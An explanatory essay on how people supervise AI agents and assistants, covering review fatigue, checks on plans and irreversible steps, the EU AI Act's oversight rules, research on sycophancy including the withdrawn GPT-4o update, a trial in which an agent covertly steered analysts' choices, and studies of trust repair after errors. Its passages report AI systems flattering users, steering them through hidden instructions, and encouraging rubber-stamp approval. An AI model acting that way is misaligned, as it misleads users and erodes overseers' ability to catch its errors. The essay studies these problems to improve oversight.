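In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broadest case that current designs undermine the people who are supposed to supervise agents. They summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's actions for accuracy, safety and side effects. The agent produces material faster than anyone can read it, so users fall back on quick judgments. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. Beginners may never acquire that knowledge.

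Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, even if no developer intends it, and these make careful review even less likely.

The argument treats fatigue and loss of skill as one problem, but they need different remedies. Fatigue builds up over an afternoon and a break may cure it, while loss of skill takes much longer and calls for practice. The evidence for fatigue is fairly good, including the falling catch rate in Anthropic's study. The evidence that people lose skill by supervising agents is thinner. Much of it comes from other kinds of automation, from users' own accounts, or from early work such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Dhanorkar's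 interviews do show a related problem, which is unfamiliarity with a particular program. One developer spent a long time on a change as small as a font size because they hadn't written the code and found it hard to follow, but they may have been as skilled as ever.

The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it in agents. A developer could look for it by checking whether outputs that users approved quickly contain more mistakes than outputs they approved slowly.

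Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, which they want developers and employers to combine:

- **Friction at important moments.** The user records a judgment before seeing the agent's, or has to answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?"
- **Review in batches.** The agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all its changes together, so that the reviewer can see how they fit.
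- **Planted errors.** The employer inserts known mistakes and sees whether the reviewer catches them. A miss can prompt a break or retraining.
- **Rotation and breaks.** People move between tasks, or between working with and without AI, and share long periods of supervision.
- **Unaided practice.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves, as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to do.
- **Independent reviewers.** The person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval, and has no output target that rewards haste.

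Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors could likewise reduce reviewers' trust in the agent unless the employer reveals each one soon afterwards. Rotation brings in someone fresh, but that person knows less about the job. Mitchell and colleagues themselves point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for example by waiting thirty seconds before clicking if the employer flags quick approvals.

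Planted errors still seem the most valuable item on the list, because they directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes. Without that measurement, an employer can't tell whether a high approval rate is due to good work or careless review.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Anthropic's data suggest that users do adapt to some extent, since they change how they supervise. It is not known whether they catch more mistakes as a result.

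### Plans, irreversible steps and samples

Another reply is that people supervise badly because designers ask them to check the wrong things. On this view, people should check the plan, any irreversible steps, and a sample of the finished work instead of approving each action. Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since their remedies include batch review and rules that reserve people's attention for decisions that need it.

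The plan is a good place to start because a person can usually judge it. The librarian may not understand a command that merges two tables, but she will see at once that a plan to merge every record with the same title would combine hundreds of different books called *Collected Poems*. She can correct this in one sentence before the agent starts. But she may then assume that the agent followed the plan. The developers in Dhanorkar's study relied heavily on this assumption when they reviewed finished work. A person who checks the plan therefore also needs to compare it later with the agent's actual changes.

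Irreversible steps need a check beforehand. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that an agent that asks only after taking an irreversible action is notifying the person, not giving them control. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, a job with 500 actions would need about four prompts. A model made these classifications from limited context, so the true share may differ, and it will be higher in some jobs.

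*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives a way to sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. The system blocks some dangerous actions, lets low-risk ones through, and asks a person about the rest. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the agent works alone until a warning sign appears, such as sensitive data or low confidence.

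Classifying actions one at a time is not enough, because small reversible steps can add up to something nobody can realistically reverse. The librarian can separate two wrongly merged records in a minute, but separating 3,000 wrongly merged pairs would take her 50 hours. The rule should therefore also count actions, and stop the agent for a review after, say, the first hundred merges.

Designers can also make a step reversible, which is often better than asking a person to approve it. If the old database stays available for a month, nobody has to make a perfect decision about deleting it late at night. Willison draws a similar conclusion from his doubts about automated review, and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

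Random samples work well for catching common mistakes. If 2% of the new records are wrong and the librarian checks 150 at random, she has a 95% chance of including at least one bad record. If she notices only half the errors she looks at, her chance of finding one falls to 78%. But if the agent has damaged one record in a thousand, a sample of 150 has only a 14% chance of including a damaged one. A random sample is of little use against a single disastrous action, so she also needs the check on irreversible steps.

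For the overnight job, she could combine the checks like this:

| When | What she checks | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent starts | The plan, especially the rule for merging duplicates | A misunderstanding that would affect the whole catalogue |
| After the first 100 merges | All 100 pairs, side by side | A merging rule that looked sensible but works badly |
| The next morning | 150 random records, and a list of places where the agent departed from the plan | Common errors, and changes she never agreed to |
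| Before the emails go out | The recipients, the number of messages and one complete example | A mistake that she can't call back |
| A month later | Whether staff have needed the old database | A reason to keep it longer |

She makes five checks instead of hundreds, most of them when she is awake and has time. This should help, but nobody has shown by how much. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, and no study described here planted a dangerous step in a plan or a batch of changes and measured how many people caught it. The 39% rejection rate shows that people engage with plans, but not whether they would catch a harmful step several pages into one.

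### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's current consolidated text, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit, but probably not the librarian's agent.

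The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases where it would be disproportionate.

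The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but these requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

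The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but making people aware of the bias may do little to prevent it. The operator in Tempe already knew she should watch the road. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the requirement will be difficult to enforce and that its focus on developers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Even with a well-designed screen, a reviewer may not check cases carefully if an employer assigns four hundred a day.

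Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" but doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch, so a court or regulator will have to decide what "effectively" means. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether they recover from the failure. A regulator could ask for these results from a test with planted errors, which would be harder to satisfy than a requirement for an on-screen approval button.

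## Designing how a conversational assistant advises, agrees and disagrees

People who review an agent's work usually look for mistakes, but an assistant can also shape a decision without making a mistake. Suppose the head of a primary school asks an assistant whether the breakfast club she started is working, and she hopes that it is. The assistant might tell her what she hopes to hear. It might also settle a question that has no single right answer, such as whether to count every pupil who signed up or only those who come regularly, and she may never notice that there was a choice.

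### Fluency, warmth and agreement

A deputy who can explain attendance figures clearly to a head teacher has usually worked through them, and one who is kind to her probably wants her to succeed. A language model can be fluent and warm whether or not its answer is right, so its manner is much weaker evidence of understanding or goodwill.

Agreement has the same problem. Suppose half of the head's plans are sound. If her deputy agrees with 90% of the sound plans and 30% of the bad ones, his agreement raises the chance that a plan is sound from 50% to 75%. If the assistant agrees with 95% of the sound plans and 90% of the bad ones, its agreement raises the chance only to 51%. The deputy's agreement therefore deserves more weight than the assistant's, even though the two sound alike in conversation.

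Human-like cues can also affect how people judge an answer. In a 2024 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, 2,165 US adults used a simulated language model. It replied either in text alone or in text and speech, and called itself either "I" or "the system". People rated the information as more accurate when they heard it as well as read it. Ratings were also higher when the model called itself "I", but only in one context.

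People can also think well of an adviser without following it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This is somewhat reassuring, though people may have firmer views about charity than about most things they ask a chatbot.

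*The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour and colleagues published in September 2026. In it, 233 people rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight times, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful. In the emotional scenarios, such as a fight with a close friend, one of the misleading advisers scored 86.5% for helpfulness and the neutral adviser 87.2%. Few commercial assistants have instructions to mislead, but the result suggests that a developer can't detect bad advice by asking users whether it helped.

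### Telling people what they want to hear

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 1.3, an early model, wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers with "Are you sure?" That model is obsolete, but they also identified a cause that applies to other models. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of answers, and people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

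A 2026 experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart shows how such a preference can arise. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) reports that 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One affirmed the user's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking more fully. The default model had about the same effects as the affirming one.

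Longer messages may partly reflect people defending themselves, and feeling that one has learned something is weak evidence of learning. The finding about the default model is more worrying, because most people never change the settings. Cheng and colleagues (2025) similarly found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) adds that in studies of advice about personal conflicts, sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship, and more likely to prefer that assistant.

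Memory can worsen an assistant's tendency to agree with its user. The Scholarly Kitchen summarises a 2026 study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to compare models with and without information about the user. Models often agreed more when they had this information, and a condensed user profile produced the largest increase for three of the five models. One model showed no significant change, so developers can evidently offer memory without this effect.

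Lee also reports a simulation from Georgia Tech in which a single instruction not to simply agree led to 73.8% fewer replies that went along with delusions. Such an instruction is easy to add, but its value depends on how else it changes the assistant's replies. If the head's assistant began to dispute her sound plans as often as her bad ones, she still couldn't tell from its agreement whether a plan was sound. Tests of sycophancy therefore need to include cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

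### When training for warmth costs accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether making a model warmer could by itself make it less reliable. They retrained five models, including GPT-4o, to reply more warmly, then gave the original and warm versions the same questions about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm versions' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher. The gap was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and about 12 when the user expressed sadness.

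Models retrained to sound cold showed no such general loss, so retraining alone doesn't explain it. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed the loss.

The researchers trained for warmth alone, so the experiment doesn't show that a warm assistant has to be less accurate. A developer could reward accuracy at the same time. The experiment does give developers a reason to test whether a user's feelings change the assistant's estimates. For example, if the head writes that she has put two years into the club and feels worn out, a good assistant might soften its tone, but its estimate of the club's effect should stay the same.

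### The model that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising poor ideas and encouraging angry or impulsive ones. OpenAI changed the model's instructions over the weekend and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

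Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to consider blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when other measures look good.

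Hall and Hart's results suggest why a trial with users failed to stop the new model. People like an affirming chatbot, at least for a while, so testing whether they like a model will tend to favour sycophancy. The experts' vague unease was better evidence, but it was not quantified.

### What two companies ask of their models

Two months before the update, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Anthropic published a comparable document, its constitution for Claude, in January 2026. The table summarises what each company asks of its models.

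| | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) | OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has | Mention uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. A hedged right answer beats no answer, and a confident wrong answer is the worst outcome |
| Asking for clarification | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, look for ways to keep working, such as making choices clear and reversible | Weigh the question against the burden of answering it. A reasonable guess with a stated assumption may be better |
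| Disagreeing | Give honest opinions and point out a course that seems mistaken, then respect the person's decision | Don't change a position merely to please the user. Act as a "firm sounding board", raise concerns, then respect the user's choice |
| Supporting the user's judgment | Offer balanced perspectives, encourage independent thinking, and avoid fostering reliance that the person wouldn't endorse on reflection | Don't steer the user, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant viewpoints |

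The two documents agree on most points and differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI is more concerned about a model pushing an agenda, while Anthropic is more concerned with what people would want on reflection. The head, for example, might be happy never to learn how to build a spreadsheet but unhappy to find that she had stopped forming her own view of her school.

Both companies ask for balance, and the need for it is easy to see when the subject is abortion or taxation. It is harder to see when a question looks like a technical detail, such as whether to count all the pupils who signed up for breakfast. The assistant and the user may both settle such a question without treating it as a matter of opinion.

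### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

People commonly assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that article, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with a randomized trial, which Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

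Each participant spent about an hour using Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for farms. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity enough (about 3% to 4%) to justify offering it to everyone instead of ending it.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the four analytical choices involved in reaching that recommendation, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. Participants could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. They could adjust for differences between the farms that used the service and those that didn't, or compare how the two groups changed over time. They could assess the effect for all member farms or only for enrolled ones, and weight farms by production or count each equally.

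For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for that side honestly, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the participants guessed that the agent had been assigned a side.

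They chose the option the agent favoured on 86% of the analytical choices, where chance would give 50%. The paper's main estimate is the same result stated as a difference. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it, and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other one, the agent's leaning has raised the share choosing that option by 72 percentage points.

Much of this influence may have come from the agent offering a view where participants had not yet formed one. KIberblick reports that the agent took a side before the participant had in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent opposed it, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them. None of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably reduced the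 effect, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its leaning shifted that choice by 17 points, equivalent to analysts following it about 59% of the time, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices. Its leanings on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but an indirect effect is easy to explain. The choices affect the estimate, and an analyst who gets 5% will probably advise the board differently from one who gets 2%.

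### What the analysts remembered

Afterwards, participants accurately recalled most of their decisions, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Participants who didn't mention the agent in their explanations may still have known where their opinions came from. Someone who accepts a good argument can give it as a reason without naming the person who made it, as most people do after a meeting. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a manager who read their explanations would usually see no sign that the agent had influenced the analysis.

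The same thing happens without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The agents' valuations followed these prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the property's features and their own judgment.

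### How far the trial's result goes

凤凰网 also reports serious errors of method or coding in 55% of analyses done without the AI agent, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, taking the agent away would restore some independence but lead to many more serious errors.

Several features of the trial limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. The agent was instructed to favour one side, which would make it more insistent than usual. The trial used only one task, with artificial data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 people had started. They also tested their own company's product, although they are unlikely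 to have invented a finding that reflects badly on it.

An agent with no assigned side still has preferences. In a separate check reported by KIberblick, Claude chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Such an agent would push most analysts the same way, whereas the coin flips in the trial at least sent different analysts in different directions.

### Influence when neither answer is wrong

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definition of overreliance, accepting a wrong output, assumes that there is a correct answer. If yield per hectare and yield relative to costs are both defensible measures, an analyst who accepts whichever one the assistant suggests has not overrelied by this definition, even if they gave the choice little thought. A reviewer checking the finished report for errors won't find one in the choice of measure.

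The trial instead measured deference, meaning whether the choice would have been different if the agent had favoured the other side. Deference isn't always a fault. The head can reasonably let an assistant choose the colours of a chart, and an analyst with no view on how to weight farms loses little by taking a suggestion. Deference becomes a problem when the choice changes the conclusion, or when other people take the conclusion as an independent judgment.

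Advice from one system can also make many people's choices more alike. Suppose fifty analysts each make four two-way choices. If each tossed a coin, about 6% of them would make any given set of four. If each instead follows the same agent 86% of the time, independently for each choice, about 55% will make exactly the agent's four. A cooperative that commissioned three reports to be safe might get three that agree because all the analysts used the same model. An ordinary agent probably argues less insistently than the one in the trial, so 55% may be too high. Still, Anthropic's constitution acknowledges the underlying problem that copies of one model make highly correlated choices.

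### Finishing more and understanding less

The trial's participants knew the methods they were using, but many of the participants in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* did not. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to work with an agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The assignment came from a real hiring test that normally allowed several days.

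The data did not record who had actually left, a pitfall mentioned in the instructions, so participants had to construct a substitute, for example by treating people with falling activity as leavers. Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same measurements that the model then used for its predictions. The model could therefore score above 90% just by recovering the agent's definition of a leaver.

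People who delegated more got more done. The nine who pasted the instructions into the agent's prompt produced notebooks that were 82% complete on average, compared with 18% for the five who explored the data and split up the task. But people who stayed more closely involved understood the result better (a rank correlation of 0.73). One designer sent only two prompts, submitted a complete notebook and scored zero on questions about its contents.

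Ma and colleagues also say that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants whose sessions aimed at completion scored 52% for validity, and those whose sessions aimed at understanding scored 62%. The gap in validity between people with high and low understanding was not significant. Of the 15 people who built a model, 11 fell into the trap, and none of the 11 noticed. Expertise seems to have helped somewhat but not nearly enough, since four of the six people with more expertise were among the 11.

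Participants' trust in AI correlated with their confidence in the result, but not with the result's quality. Participants were also poor judges of their own involvement. Seven of the 12 with less expertise said they kept more control when working with agents than they did in the session, and none said they kept less. However, they were describing their usual work, which may differ from a rushed test on unfamiliar data. The half-hour limit must also have sharpened the trade-off between finishing and understanding, and a sample of 20 people from one company can only suggest a pattern. Still, the study gives a reason to doubt any remedy that depends on users noticing for themselves how much they have handed over to agents.

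### Remedies for influence that nobody notices

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own. This would address the 77% of decisions in which the agent spoke first. It wouldn't be enough alone, given how many people switched sides when the agent argued against them, and a novice may have no view to give. (Answer-first designs also demand more effort and can make people cling to a first guess.)

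Asking for the user's view first also gives a sycophantic assistant a view to agree with. A developer could reduce this risk by having the assistant record its own assessment before it asks, then show the user both views. If the head says she thinks the club is a success, she could then see whether the assistant's earlier assessment was the same.

The researchers also suggest that the assistant make the best case for each option. Their agent influenced people mainly by arguing for only one, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Arguing both sides suits a choice between defensible measures. It would be harmful for a question with a right answer, such as whether a model may predict its own definition, because a good case for the wrong option would mislead people. A model may also write a stronger case for the option it prefers. Developers could test for this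 by assigning the agent a preference at random, as in the trial, then telling it to argue both sides and checking whether people's choices still follow the preference.

An assistant can also list the choices it made on its own. Of the three remedies, this has the most direct evidence, although the studies are small. According to Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an article written by AI, researchers at the University of Washington had 48 novice analysts review an agent's results. Showing alternative analyses reduced their deference to an extreme result by about 0.6 standard deviations, but added about 138 seconds of review and required more mental effort. Showing nine alternatives had no clear benefit over showing three.

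Pipeline Mag also describes a prototype from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto that marks each choice the user's request left open. The 16 people who tried it considered more alternatives they wouldn't have thought of themselves, but their median rating of mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5. Neither study involved real stakes, and neither compared marking choices afterwards with asking about them beforehand.

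Marking choices seems the best place to start, because a user can't ask for the alternative to a choice she doesn't know exists. Two extra minutes also add little to an hour-long analysis. The wording matters, though. In a separate exercise without AI, Ma and colleagues found that most participants caught errors stated openly in a report's text, while none caught an interpretation that contradicted the numbers beside it. A user can more easily challenge "I counted only regular attenders" than a line of code that does the same thing.

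The user should spend time only on choices that could affect the conclusion. Turner wants an analyst to be able to say how the conclusions might change under the alternatives, and an agent can often find this out by running them. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, which an agent could run in minutes. If all 16 show the advice service clearing the board's threshold, the choices can go in a footnote. If only half do, whoever signs the report should make those choices deliberately.

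### A conversation about the breakfast club

The head teacher writes, "Is the breakfast club working? I've put two years into it, and the governors meet on Thursday." The assistant replies that it can see why this matters to her. Before opening the attendance registers, it asks, "What change would persuade you that it's working?" She hasn't thought about this, and after a minute she answers, "Fewer children arriving late, and fewer days missed."

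The assistant runs the figures and reports, "Lateness fell, but absence hardly changed. I also made a choice you should check. I counted all 40 pupils who signed up, and their late arrivals fell from 10 a term to 7. If you count only the 15 who come most days, they fell from 12 to 6." She asks which figure is right. "Both are. The first is better for deciding whether the school should keep offering the club, because it includes families who signed up and rarely came. The second better describes the pupils who use it, though their parents may also have been the ones trying hardest to get them in on time."

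She is disappointed by the finding on absence. "But the parents tell me their children miss fewer days now. Are you sure?" The assistant checks the registers again and gives the same answer. "Yes, for the group as a whole. Some children may well have improved, and I can look at them one by one if you give me their names. But I wouldn't tell the governors that the club has cut absence."

She decides to use the figure for all 40 pupils because the governors are paying for the whole club. She writes under it that the assistant suggested both ways of counting, that she chose this one, and that the other shows a larger fall.

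## Repairing trust after errors and keeping it accurate through updates

The head teacher used her assistant for one conversation, but people who use one every day see how it performs over time. Suppose an accounts clerk at a food wholesaler has an assistant read 1,000 supplier invoices a month and enter the amounts for payment. It reads 99% of the 800 printed invoices correctly and 60% of the 200 handwritten ones. If the clerk knew these rates, she would check only the handwritten invoices, and about eight errors a month would get through. But she doesn't, so she has to learn from the mistakes she happens to notice.

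### How trust changes with experience

New users have to base their trust on something other than experience with the system. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, mention stereotypes, certificates and earlier dealings with its supplier. They also cite an experiment in which describing a chatbot to people beforehand changed how trustworthy and effective they found it.

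In the best-known research on how people respond to an algorithm's mistakes, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, often their own. People who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

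An early mistake should lower trust more than a late one. Suppose the clerk starts with no idea how accurate the assistant is and estimates its accuracy with a standard rule that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After five correct invoices, her estimate would be 86%, and one mistake would cut it to 75%. After 500 correct invoices, one mistake would cut it only from 99.8% to 99.6%. A sharp reaction to an early error can therefore be reasonable, but Dietvorst's participants were wrong to turn down the better forecaster.

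Later studies suggest that people can get past this reaction. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites a study in which people's trust in a robot grew over several sessions although its error rate stayed the same. In another, logistics workers came to trust an imperfect planning system as they learned to anticipate and correct its suggestions. The workers' growing trust is a good sign because they had learned where to intervene, but the people in the robot study may simply have got used to the errors.

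Tabatabaei and colleagues also tested whether repeating one kind of failure affects trust differently from making several kinds. Fifty-four people each solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. The robot either froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick one up because its gripper hadn't fully closed. Some people saw the same failure three times and others saw one of each. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the failure was always the same.

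If an AI assistant always misreads handwritten sevens, a clerk who uses it knows what to check, but if it makes a new kind of mistake every week, she can't safely leave anything unchecked.

Trust can recover slowly because someone who stops using a system no longer sees it succeed. If the clerk goes back to typing in every invoice herself, the assistant could improve greatly without her finding out.

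### Apology, explanation, denial and promise

Researchers have mostly studied four things a system can say after a mistake. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes how each is supposed to work. The examples and the last column apply this to the clerk.

| Response | Example | How it is supposed to restore trust | What the clerk learns about the next invoice |
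|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I got that total wrong." | She forgives the mistake | Nothing |
| Explanation | "I read a handwritten 1 as a 7." | She understands the mistake | What to check, if the explanation is true |
| Denial | "I read it correctly, so the scan must be bad." | She blames something else | The wrong thing to check, unless the scan really is bad |
| Promise | "I'll get the next one right." | She thinks about the future instead of the past | Nothing, unless something has changed |

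Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared all four responses in a simulated warehouse, where a robot fetched boxes and a person checked their serial numbers. The study had 240 participants, according to *Robot* (2023), a University of Michigan School of Information news release. After three mistakes, no response had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. Denial did worst, and the other three did about equally well. But the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end, so they couldn't tell whether an apology worked the first time and became less effective with repetition.

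A larger experiment measured trust before and after each mistake. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, assigned 400 people to five groups of 80. In four groups, the robot fetched the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten tries. Depending on the group, it then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent. In the fifth group, it made no mistakes.

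None of the three responses had a significant effect on its own, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect. Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could have feelings. For each extra point on the scale measuring this belief, the change in trust was 0.44 points more favourable after an apology, compared with 0.15 after silence. Esterwood and Robert conclude that the same is true of denials, but the evidence is weaker because the denial group's figure (0.32) did not differ significantly from the silent group's.

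The setting also limits what both experiments can show. Participants could catch every wrong box by comparing two numbers, and in the larger study they earned a point for doing so. It may be harder to regain the trust of a clerk who learns of an error from an angry supplier she has underpaid.

Promising to do better is risky if the mistake might happen again. *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023) found that a robot that made a promise and then broke it lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. This is a particular problem for language-model assistants, which can easily write "I'll be more careful" but may have no way to keep the promise. Unless the assistant stores the correction or its developer changes the model, it will probably misread the next handwritten seven the same way.

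Whether an explanation repairs trust depends on the reason it gives for the error. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a partner led participants into a hazard and then gave one of two reasons. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, the explanation repaired every aspect of its perceived trustworthiness. When it said it had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the risk, people regained confidence in its ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. Users should react similarly to an agent that skips a check to save time and honestly explains why. Their reaction would be justified, since the agent may make the same choice again.

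### What a chatbot gains by correcting itself

Research on language-model assistants is more recent and limited. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake, but disagreed about which kind suited a hallucination. The study tested a single scripted apology after the user had pointed out the error, and the apologies people prefer may not be the ones that restore their trust.

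Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, compared three sources of correction after a chatbot's error. People made small talk with a chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false about food or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page. Sen and Lee recruited 120 people, though their statistics correspond to 102.

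| Who corrected the mistake | Drew's trustworthiness afterwards (out of 7) | Fall in belief in the false statement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 3.00 |
| A web page | 4.76 | 2.61 |

The three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally, but people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself. Sen and Lee say that self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. But they didn't measure trust before the error, so Drew may have lost some trust in all three groups.

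The design also shows how trust can rise without an improvement in reliability. Drew made the same mistake in every group, and the researchers had scripted its correction. In ordinary use, people have more reason to trust a system that finds its own mistakes, since it will probably leave fewer for others to find. But when a chatbot corrects itself, it can sound just as honest whether it corrects one error in ten or nine.

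### Restoring trust or restoring its accuracy

Most of these experiments count a response as successful if trust goes back up, which is a poor measure for the clerk. Suppose she notices that the assistant has overpaid a supplier by £600 and starts checking all 1,000 invoices. At a minute each, the 800 extra checks take over 13 hours a month and catch about eight errors. She now trusts the assistant too little on printed invoices.

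If the assistant then apologises so well that she stops checking altogether, 88 errors a month will get through, 80 of them on handwritten invoices. Her payments will be much less accurate because the apology restored her trust. A more useful response would be, "I misread the handwriting on that invoice. I get about four in ten handwritten invoices wrong and about one in a hundred printed ones, so please check the handwritten ones." This may lower her overall opinion of the assistant, but it would get her to check the 200 handwritten invoices again.

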